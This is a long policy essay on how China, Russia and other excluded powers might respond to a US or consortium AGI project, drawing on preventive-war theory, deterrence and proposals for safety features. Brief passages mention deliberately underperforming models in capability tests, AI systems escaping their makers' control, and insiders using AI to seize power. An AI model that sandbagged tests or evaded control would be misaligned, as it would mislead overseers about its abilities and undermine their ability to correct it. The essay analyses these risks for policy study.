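# How Excluded Great Powers Might Respond to a National or Consortium AGI Project

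## Proposals for a single AGI project and the powers they leave out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all economically valuable mental work. Several competing private companies are trying to build it. Since 2024, a number of American officials and researchers have proposed centralization, which means putting the most advanced work into a single project run by the US government, alone or with other governments. Some supporters mainly want the United States to build AGI before China does. Others care more about safety, since companies in a race have reasons to skimp on testing, and a project with no close rival could slow down when something looked wrong. Either way, most governments would be outside the project, and a few of them are powerful enough to act in response.

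Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. Writers in this debate do not always separate the two terms, but the difference matters because a state might tolerate a rival that automates office work and still regard a rival with superintelligence as a threat to its survival.

A national project is owned or directed by a single government, while a consortium is funded and overseen by several. An excluded power is a major state with no share in the control of the project, even if it buys the project's services or receives some of its profits. The project's lead is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is in time, and so the longest it could pause before the rival overtook it.

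An excluded power could try to steal the project's AI model or sabotage the computing capacity behind it. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Secret theft has much the same effect. Computing capacity is the stock of specialised chips needed to train and run models, along with the buildings, electricity and cooling that keep the chips working. It is an attractive target for sabotage because it is bulky, hard to hide and slow to replace.

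### A project for the United States alone

The best-known proposal, and one of the shortest, is in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. The commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and they listed this first among the ten recommendations they considered most important. They said Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, with funding to match. Congress should also have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top grade in a system that gives urgent government orders priority at suppliers. Both measures are meant to speed up development, and neither addresses safety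 or how China might react.

All twelve commissioners voted for the report as a whole, so the vote doesn't show that each of them supported an AGI project. Their definition of AGI also sets a higher bar than the usual one, since it covers systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to superintelligence, and a reader in Beijing could reasonably take the recommendation as a bid for AI well beyond the level of human workers. Michael Kuiken, then a commissioner and now the vice chair, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover and that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, but that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch.

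Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, tried to work out how such a project could be carried out. They spent a year on the research and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, researchers at the leading AI companies, former state hackers and constitutional lawyers. They want superintelligence, which they define as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, to be "built by, secured in, and controlled from America". They leave open whether the government should nationalise the companies, hire them as contractors or only steer them with money and infrastructure. They focus mostly on security. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and they conclude that the United States has no lead until it fixes this, because the Chinese government may learn of an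 American company's discoveries before the American government does.

Much of this rests on anonymous interviews and redacted passages, so an outsider cannot check it. Some of the interviewees are also trained to find ways to destroy buildings. Still, some of the details are concrete. One special forces operator estimated that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large AI data centre. The site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months and possibly a year. According to the paper, such a facility is worth about $2 billion, and simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack.

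The Harrises also want to tie the project from the start to offensive counterintelligence operations that would disrupt similar projects in adversary countries. Those operations would use each new AI capability that could give America more time. An excluded power would therefore have to worry about falling behind, and also about the project's owners attacking whatever it built to catch up. The Harrises take seriously the possibility that nobody can control superintelligence, and they want the project to test its control techniques before deciding which capabilities to develop. But because of China, they weigh that against what they call an imperative for speed.

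Of the powers that a US-only project would leave out, China is the most important because, according to Harris and Harris, it has the technical talent, energy production and (for now) access to chips that a real competitor needs. Russia is much weaker in AI but has a large nuclear arsenal and capable intelligence services, so it could more plausibly sabotage an AGI project than build one. India also has nuclear weapons, as well as many engineers and a long history of staying out of other countries' blocs.

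The list also includes Britain, France, Japan and America's other allies, which is a problem for the US-only design because it depends on foreign suppliers. Taiwan, a close partner but not a treaty ally, fabricates and packages most AI chips. One Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers even when the servers are switched off. The Harrises treat this dependence mainly as a security weakness, to be fixed by moving production to the US over some years. It is also a diplomatic problem, because the project would be asking for parts from governments and firms it had excluded from its decisions.

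### A coalition, or everyone

The second form of project would include the allies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes on how governments might develop AGI together, mainly proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led project modeled on the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. Another note in the series warns that if AI begins to improve itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having chosen that. The note concludes that a coalition of democracies should build AGI under arrangements that everyone understands to be temporary, and that countries outside the coalition should get large benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty.

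If the winner of the race to build AGI might end up governing the world, China and Russia have strong reason to fear losing, so any reassurances would have to be very credible. Forethought presents the series as work in progress from a line of research it does not currently plan to continue, so the proposals are better treated as sketches than as worked-out plans.

A coalition of democracies would deliberately exclude China and Russia. India would qualify if membership were open to democracies, but not if it followed America's existing military alliances. Allies would be included but might have limited influence. Under the Intelsat plan, the United States would make the day-to-day decisions, and the other members would have real influence over only a limited number of questions.

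A global body would, in its pure form, give every major power a share of control. Forethought notes that scholars often use the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund jointly, as a historical model. A shared global laboratory might look like a CERN open to China. Other global proposals would govern AI rather than build it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, mentions proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Forethought's own global idea is a convention. Once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call other nations together to draft treaties, though Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work. A state could still refuse to join a global body, or join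 and find that its vote counted for little, and it might then behave much like an excluded power.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has not set up any of these kinds of project. Private companies still build the most advanced models, and Gibbons points out that single individuals, such as Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, still decide whether to release them. However, the government has gained much more influence over those decisions.

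In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top AI models before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order provided the basis for proper regulation but made none of it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, worries that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed the ordinary rulemaking process. Heath's concern gained some support that same month, when the government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system.

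The administration has not published the framework, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to get information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner lists among the open questions whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies have therefore already experienced exclusion on a small scale, without any national project. In June a decision in Washington cut off their citizens' access to two leading models, and allies still do not know what the rules are.

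The federal programme that most resembles a national AGI project is the Genesis Mission. The White House launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy, whose secretary, Chris Wright, had earlier that year called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, updated 2026) describes a single integrated system that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI. But the mission's stated aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) puts its scale at $5 billion, and several agencies are contributing.

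The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) shows most clearly what the money buys. Twelve projects shared $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. They include a simulated twin of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures for designing crops and microbes, and software to run particle accelerators. The first year's portfolio came to 297 projects. These projects apply AI to science and leave frontier development with the companies. Nothing in the list looks like an attempt to build AGI, so the Genesis Mission is not a national AGI project in the sense relevant here.

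The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 is not an AGI project either, despite its name. It is a task force that will coordinate policy and consult AI companies, religious organisations and consumers, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will head it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The name follows from Trump's new habit of calling AI in general "super intelligence" (The American Bazaar, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026).

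People are still calling for real centralization. Ackerman (2026) argued for public ownership at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) describes Congress and the president as far from consensus on the government's role.

Foreign governments may be less calm about all this. They see a "Manhattan Project 2", a mission to advance "Super Intelligence" and a force under the head of US intelligence, and they cannot be sure what is happening behind the announcements. Americans draw similar inferences about China. When China announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure in early 2025, Harris and Harris wrote that one could view it as a first decisive move towards a nationally coordinated superintelligence strategy. A rival might therefore start reacting to a national project before one exists.

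### How an excluded power might respond

An excluded power could start a counterproject, meaning a rival AGI effort, or speed up one it already had. It could also try to stop the front project. It could do this through sabotage, which is covert or deniable damage, for example through doctored components or a cyberattack, or through a preventive attack, which is an open attack to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. Or it could rely on deterrence, threatening serious harm if the project went past a certain point and hoping never to have to carry out the threat. The best-known deterrence scheme is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, under which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

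An excluded power could combine these responses. Harris and Harris describe a sequence that former intelligence professionals considered a very real possibility under present conditions. An American company gets noticeably close to superintelligence. China sees this and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. It then hands the stolen technology to its own leading firms and quietly sabotages the American company's further progress to give them time to finish. Harris and Harris doubt that any defence could be perfect. They would settle for security good enough that the victim could identify the attacker, because this would make a threat of retaliation believable and so help deter attacks. An excluded power might also bargain for a place in the project, and it matters a great deal whether offering it one would make the hostile responses less likely.

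No state has yet responded to a national or consortium AGI project, because there has been no such project, so the evidence is indirect. Theories of war explain why a state might strike a rival before the rival grows stronger, but they cannot predict how a particular leader will see those incentives. Formal models and crisis exercises address the case more directly, but they rely on invented assumptions. History offers real decisions with real stakes, above all from the early nuclear age. Gibbons warns, however, that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a model that anyone can use, which is the source of much of the danger she sees in AI. A closed government project would be more like the Manhattan Project in this respect than today's companies are, so the nuclear record may fit the proposals better than it fits the present. The current actions of China and other states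 are the only evidence about the actual governments concerned, but those governments are reacting to private companies and American export controls, and a declared state project to acquire superintelligence could look very different to them.

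## How a rival's reaction changes the safety gains of centralization

People who want a single AGI project for the sake of safety expect three benefits, all of which depend partly on how China responds. American companies would stop racing each other. The project would have a longer lead over China and could use some of that lead to pause development. The model weights would also be harder to steal.

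Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson went through these effects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they assume that only the United States and China have plausible AGI developers, as they explain in the LessWrong version. They call the essay a rough research note. It contains no formal model, so it is more useful as a list of effects than as a guide to their size.

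### What one project would gain if nobody reacted

Merging the companies would remove most of their reason to race, but Hadshar and Davidson suspect this gain is smaller than it looks. Teams within one project can still race each other, and the government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competition can even improve safety, since companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

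Pooling computing power would lengthen the lead, which could allow a longer pause. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) agree that centralization could extend the American lead, and add that a later halt might be easier to arrange with fewer developers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt, and consider a national project too dangerous to attempt, so they have no motive to overstate its benefits.

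To protect the model weights, a single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them with, and probably access to the government's best security.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion suggested that centralization would also improve safety by reducing the number of independent attempts at AGI. If each attempt carries, say, a 5% risk of producing an AI that turns against people, the reader argued, the world should make as few as possible. Three companies would then carry a combined risk of about 14%, and one project 5%. If the project provoked a Chinese counterproject that would not otherwise have existed, the total would rise to almost 10%. But China already has serious AI companies, so its reaction would more likely make an existing attempt hastier than add a new one. Davidson thought the reader was overlooking the opposite possibility, that one responsible company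 could rescue everyone by working out how to make advanced AI safe and sharing the method.

### Speeding up, obstruction and the politics of pausing

If the US merged its AI projects, China might merge its own. The US lead might then stay the same, or shrink if China centralized faster and more efficiently, as Hadshar and Davidson think it might. China could also try to slow the American project. Hadshar and Davidson give the example of a blockade of Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, but don't estimate how likely it is. A blockade would also hurt American AI development if it were spread across several private companies, so it counts against centralization only to the extent that a single project would make it more likely. Bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas might also slow the project, even if China did nothing.

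Even a long lead makes the project safer only if its leaders are willing to use it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson argue that if the project was started partly to beat China, the government might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead than the companies would have had. The American proposals so far give this argument some support, since the congressional commission wanted a programme dedicated to "racing". Gibbons, who thinks some nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, but a president who has announced a race will find it hard to ask for that time.

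*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warns that if safety tests on a new model are inconclusive, a project that fears a rival will overtake it might accept some risk of catastrophe and continue.

A rival's fear can drive racing even if it is inaccurate, because racing depends on the lead that people believe they have, as Hadshar and Davidson point out in a footnote. The size of a lead is hard to measure. Barnett and Scher note that developers can deliberately make a model underperform in tests, or lock some of its abilities behind a password.

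### Theft of the weights

A national project would have better security than a company, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson think it might attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier, before its defences were finished. It could also be harder to guard if it grew very large. In the LessWrong discussion, Hadshar gave the example of a government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with a single project of 1,000.

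China would be one of the last to give up trying to steal the model weights, because it has more skill and resources than most others and a stronger reason to try. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralization would protect the weights better against other thieves than against China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States likewise prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

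A commenter in the LessWrong discussion used made-up numbers to argue that one target is still safer than three. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three companies, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance of success against each might fall to 33%. But the chance that at least one theft succeeds would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. On these assumptions, three companies would be safer only if the chance against each fell below about 21%.

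The calculation assumes that the three thefts are independent and the three models equally worth stealing. If one company is well ahead, a thief gains much less by stealing from the others. Hadshar also replied to another reader, who thought several projects would be only as secure as the weakest. She said the test was whether each project could be secure enough. She expected that the US government could protect between two and five projects to level four, and maybe level five, of a five-level security scale. Level five should withstand the best efforts of the most capable states.

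### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that nobody should be very confident that centralization would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project and one government. They also guess that it would probably intensify the race with China, in which case it would do little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover or to help the United States get AGI first.

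They say this could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to speed up as much as the United States, if the American merger goes surprisingly smoothly, or if only a single project can have good enough security. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many people in the field would. Someone with a higher estimate could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project. In a later comment on LessWrong, Davidson wrote that he had become more worried about races. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

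### The reaction that private companies already cause

China already reacts to American AI, and would continue to if private companies kept doing the work. Only the additional reaction to a state project should therefore count against centralization.

Barnett and Scher expect China to react very differently to a national project than to private companies. They think China won't feel compelled to race or resort to sabotage if companies develop AI in what looks like the ordinary course of business and the government shows no overt sign of wanting to disempower China. A national project would probably alarm it. In their own judgement, the risk of war is high with a national project and medium with lightly regulated companies, while the risk of losing control of AI is high in both cases.

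This picture of a calm China was open to dispute in 2025, when Harris and Harris wrote that the race to superintelligence "is already on", and it is harder to believe now. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an American "soft nationalization" in which AI companies stay private but operate increasingly like strategic infrastructure. It cites reports that the National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It also argues that as the American case for keeping advanced AI from China grows stronger, China has more reason to treat the companies as part of a national security project. If Beijing already sees them that way, an official project would come as less of a shock.

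But China also has room to do more. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. China could therefore shift money, chips and people to AGI from other kinds of AI. An American state project aimed at AGI would give Chinese supporters of such a shift one of their strongest arguments.

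Centralization probably provokes some extra reaction from China, but the extra reaction is smaller than China's total reaction. The extra reaction also shrinks as the US government takes more control of the companies without merging them.

### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how finely balanced this can be. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that several American companies have an 8-month lead over China, with a 40% risk that China steals the weights, which would cut the lead to 1 month. The expected lead is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

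0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 months

Now the government merges the companies. Pooling their computing power adds 4 months to the lead, but China speeds up in response and removes 5, which leaves 7. The 8-month lead at the start already allowed for China's reaction to the companies, so these 5 months are purely the extra reaction. Better security outweighs China's greater efforts at theft, and the risk falls to 30%:

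0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.2 months

The merger has gained nothing. If China had not sped up at all, the expected lead would have been 8.7 months.

| Arrangement | Lead without theft | Risk of theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | 8 months | 40% | 5.2 months |
| One project, China gains 4 months | 8 months | 30% | 5.9 months |
| One project, China gains 5 months | 7 months | 30% | 5.2 months |
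| One project, China gains 6 months | 6 months | 30% | 4.5 months |

A one-month difference in how much China accelerates determines whether centralization helps or hurts. A ten-percentage-point difference in the risk of theft matters almost as much, because it changes the expected lead by about 0.6 months. Nobody can forecast China's acceleration or the risk of theft that precisely.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a plan for a leading company that relies on a lead of 2 to 9 months, and a plan for a US government effort that relies on a lead of 1 to 3 years. In the example, pooling raises the project's lead to 12 months, the bottom of the government range, and China's acceleration reduces it to the company range.

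Two arrangements with the same expected lead can also differ in safety. Suppose a dangerous fault takes six months to fix. The companies have a 60% chance of having that long, and the single project, whose lead is at most seven months, has a 70% chance. If the fix takes seven and a half months, the companies still have a 60% chance of having enough time, but the project has no chance.

The example also assumes that a company could use its whole lead over China for a pause. But a company that paused alone might be overtaken by an American competitor long before China caught up, unless the government made all the American companies pause together. This favours the single project, but the political pressure to beat China counts against it.

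### Safeguards against outside threats

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance to propose seven safety features that would make a US government project less dangerous if it happened. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralize. Several of the features deal with rivals.

She wants a geopolitics division, perhaps an office in the Defense Department, to track other countries' progress and prepare for crises. It would monitor the electricity use of Chinese data centres, follow chip smuggling and keep lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. It would be strictly separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. She cites the Manhattan Project, where some scientists later came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had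 made the work less cautious. She also cites the panic in January 2025 over R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because later analysis suggested that its performance could have been predicted from existing trends. Separation would remove one motive for exaggeration, although a defence ministry may have other motives to exaggerate.

The division would write plans for at least five crises, in about as much detail as America's Cold War plan for nuclear war:

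- The project pauses because of an imminent catastrophic risk.
- A nuclear-armed state threatens military action, possibly including nuclear strikes, because it believes the project is close to a decisive advantage.
- China achieves AGI first, or is about to.
- A well-resourced state steals the weights.
- People inside the project try to use its AI to seize power.

In the first case, Hastings-Woodhouse says the United States should tell China about the pause, ideally provide evidence of the danger that China can verify, and start work towards a non-proliferation treaty. If the evidence convinced China, both sides might stop, but otherwise the United States would have told China exactly when to speed up its own development.

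The president could order an immediate halt to training, for instance during a diplomatic crisis with a state that was worried about American progress. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks, which would protect them from hackers but rule out a remote off switch. The order would therefore go through a designated person inside the project. Junior technical staff could also stop a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour, because a saboteur could fake a safety concern to stop training.

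Most of these measures would help the project cope with a hostile reaction. The verification project she proposes might make the reaction milder, because it would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI. One of the Energy Department's national laboratories could run it, and researchers there would study on-site inspections, remote sensing and chips with built-in controls that block forbidden computations. She cites an estimate that a convincing prototype of such chips would take about 18 months. She would keep this work outside the secret core of the AGI project so that other countries could take part. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests, while both were still building nuclear weapons.

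## Strategic theory: when a state attacks before its rival grows stronger

An excluded power that sees an American AGI project pulling ahead might conclude that its position will only get worse, and that if it is ever going to fight, it should fight now. Political scientists developed the theory of preventive attacks long before anyone applied it to AI. The theory also explains why an American promise to use AGI with restraint might not reassure China, even if it were sincere.

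### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

War is puzzling if leaders are rational, because it destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Suppose two countries both want something worth 100. The stronger one has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger country can expect 60 from a war and the weaker one 20, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 60 and 80. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that bargains like this exist under very broad conditions.

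He found two main reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. First, leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reason to bluff, so the two sides may disagree about which bargains are acceptable. Second, a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, which is known as the commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes how this frustrates both sides. The rising state would like to guarantee its good behaviour, and the declining state would like to accept the guarantee, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. "Declining" here means only relative to the rival, so China could be making fast progress in AI and still be the declining state.

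Fearon argues that a state's growing power does not cause war by itself, because the rising state could in principle compensate its rival. War becomes a risk when the compensation needed is more than the two states have to divide today. The rising state must then promise to give the rest later, when it will be strong enough to refuse, so its rival has a reason to attack now. This makes a large, sudden shift in power much more dangerous than a gradual one.

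*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. The first country to build AGI, or the first consortium, could share the benefits, and even the control, with other countries, although people often describe AGI as indivisible because only one project can be first. On Powell's view, the obstacle is that the other countries have no way to make the winner keep a promise to share.

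### A simple condition for attack

A simple model combines these considerations. Let everything the two states dispute be worth 1 each year. The rising state's share, which reflects how well it would do in a war, is p₁ now and will be p₂ once it has grown stronger. Let w be the weight leaders give to all later years combined, relative to this year, and c the attacker's losses from war.

If the declining state goes to war now, it locks in today's balance of power and can expect its present share, 1 − p₁, this year and in every later year:

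(1 − p₁)(1 + w) − c

If it waits, the most that the rising state can offer is the whole stake this year. After that, the declining state gets only 1 − p₂ a year, whatever the rising state has promised:

1 + w(1 − p₂)

Attack pays if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

w(p₂ − p₁) > p₁ + c

The left side is what the declining state would lose in later years by waiting. On the right, p₁ is the most the rising state can still concede today, since the declining state already has the rest.

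Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States and China are evenly matched now, so p₁ = 0.5, and that an American AGI project would raise the American share to p₂ = 0.9. If Chinese leaders value each year at 90% of the year before, then w = 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The left side is then 3.6, so attacking is worthwhile only if c is below 3.1, or roughly three years' worth of everything in dispute. Losing several major cities would be a far greater loss for China than that, so China has no incentive to attack openly if a nuclear reply is likely.

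The decision to attack depends as much on beliefs as on costs. If Chinese leaders think the shift in power is only 10% likely, the left side falls to 0.36. That is less than p₁ alone, so attacking would not make sense even if it had no costs. For such an attack to make sense, they would have to think the shift at least 14% likely.

A figure as low as 10% may be plausible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. But IAPS also expects China to follow American progress closely and competently, so strong enough American results could overcome that scepticism.

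### What the condition leaves out

The condition's most important omission is that the attack may fail. It assumes that war permanently stops the rising state's growth, but a country that has lost its data centres still has its engineers and can rebuild. If the attack might not stop the project, the left side has to be multiplied by the probability that it does. If the attack only delays the project, the attacker benefits only for the length of the delay.

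| Change to the example | Attack pays only if its cost is below |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 |
| The attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project | 1.3 |
| The attack delays the project by two years | 0.18 |
| The attack delays the project by one year | Never pays |
| The shift in power comes in eight equal yearly steps | Never pays |

In the last row, each step is only 0.05, and 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, which is less than 0.5. The United States could compensate China for each small loss as it came. A slower project would therefore be less likely to provoke an attack, provided China could see that it was going slowly. It would also leave more time for safety work.

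All these results assume that the United States would give up everything in dispute for a year to keep the peace, which no president would do. If the United States offers nothing, p₁ disappears from the right side of the condition, and a one-year delay becomes worth having at any cost below 0.36. This makes cheap sabotage look much more attractive than war. The cheap strike on a data centre that Harris and Harris describe could cause up to a year's delay. The attacker's actual losses would depend mostly on whether it was caught.

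The condition also assumes that each country acts as a single rational decision-maker and that the excluded power fears only its rival's strength. China might also fear that the United States would lose control of its AI. A share of the profits would not reduce that fear, but evidence that the project was safe might.

### Burdette and Demelash on the risk of attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most direct application of this theory to AGI. It uses a framework of four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes at length in *Import AI 430*.

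Their first variable is the kind of shift in power that leaders expect. They think the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. Clark points out that the risk would fall if AI spread slowly through economies and armies, because states that were behind would feel they had time to catch up.

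A state's decision to attack also depends on how effective the available forms of attack are. If AGI depends on enormous computing power, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker cannot stop the work by hitting a few critical sites. A single project could follow this advice, but its leaders would have to resist putting their best chips and people in one place.

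The third variable is what the attacker could lose from each form of attack, including through escalation. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might risk using force if they expected the shift in power to leave them at the mercy of deadly enemies and believed they could prevent the shift without starting a general war.

Finally, a state's decision to attack depends partly on whether its leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. By conflict, Burdette and Demelash mean either a war or excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger. The algebra above assumes that the stronger state will take whatever it can, but leaders might expect better of some rivals than of others, and how a project is announced could affect their expectations. A project accompanied by offensive operations against foreign AI projects, as Harris and Harris propose, would lead China to expect the worst.

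Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The abstract of a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, a broader category than war.

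The simple condition suggests one reason for this. Suppose the United States has AGI and 90% of the stake, and China is about to catch up and take half. The United States is now the declining state. The shift is 0.4, as before, but China has only 0.1 to offer as compensation, so attacking is worthwhile at any cost below 3.5 instead of 3.1. A state with AGI could also expect to win more easily, which might matter more than this small difference.

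This finding weakens the safety case for centralization. Supporters want the project to use its lead to pause development, but the lead would shrink during a pause. As China caught up, the American government could end the pause, accept the loss of its monopoly or attack the Chinese counterproject. Starting a counterproject is therefore risky for China as well, and the risk is greatest when the counterproject is about to succeed.

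*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, also starts from Fearon's 1995 article but finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. Burdette and Demelash write about AGI rather than superintelligence, so some of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about the size of the shift in power. The two findings are also compatible, since a 5% chance of war between nuclear powers could be called both "low" and "significant".

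### Whether AGI would undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and that fear of a rival getting AGI first therefore doesn't justify a frantic race or a preventive attack.

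To escape that threat, a state with AGI would need either to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. The rival could also use decoys or make some decisions by tossing a coin in private. Even a superintelligence could not predict those decisions, because it would have no way of getting the information it needed.

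Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be harder still. Even if it stopped every missile, a rival could smuggle bombs into the country or deliver them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker one. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

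In the simple condition, nuclear weapons raise the cost of an attack and limit how much the rising state can gain. If China's arsenal kept the American share from rising above 0.6, the left side would be only 0.9, and an attack would be worthwhile only if its cost were below 0.4.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly argue in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the United States is limited in what it can make Russia do, even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. On issues that matter enough to them, the Russians can threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that an AGI might not be able to disarm a country by hacking, because it would have no reliable way to reach systems that aren't connected to outside networks.

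In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale thinks that a disarming strike could become feasible if AI greatly accelerated military research and made large structures in space much cheaper. Satellite constellations could then track submarines and mobile launchers, and better missile defences could intercept the few surviving weapons. This scenario requires several difficult technologies to arrive together, and a rival would probably notice the satellites going up. It still shows that speed matters, because the threatened state needs time to adapt. Fearon expects that state to adapt, but accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike until it does.

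Fearon is most convincing about invasion and conquest. He accepts that AGI might help a state seize territory that its opponent doesn't regard as vital, and says better targeting could matter in a Chinese attack on Taiwan, for example. He considers mass mind control fanciful, but is unsure what anyone could do about an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own initiative. If China mainly feared that an American project would lose control of its AI, having nuclear weapons would do little to reassure it, because an AI that nobody controls may not respond to threats.

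### What leaders believe, and how long they are unsure

Fearon's argument can only reassure leaders who accept it. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection, says that decision-makers' beliefs matter more for stability than how fast AGI is actually approaching or what it will do. The collection's editors call a disarming strike a technical fantasy, but a leader who fears that a rival is close to being able to carry one out might still attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND exercises who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses.

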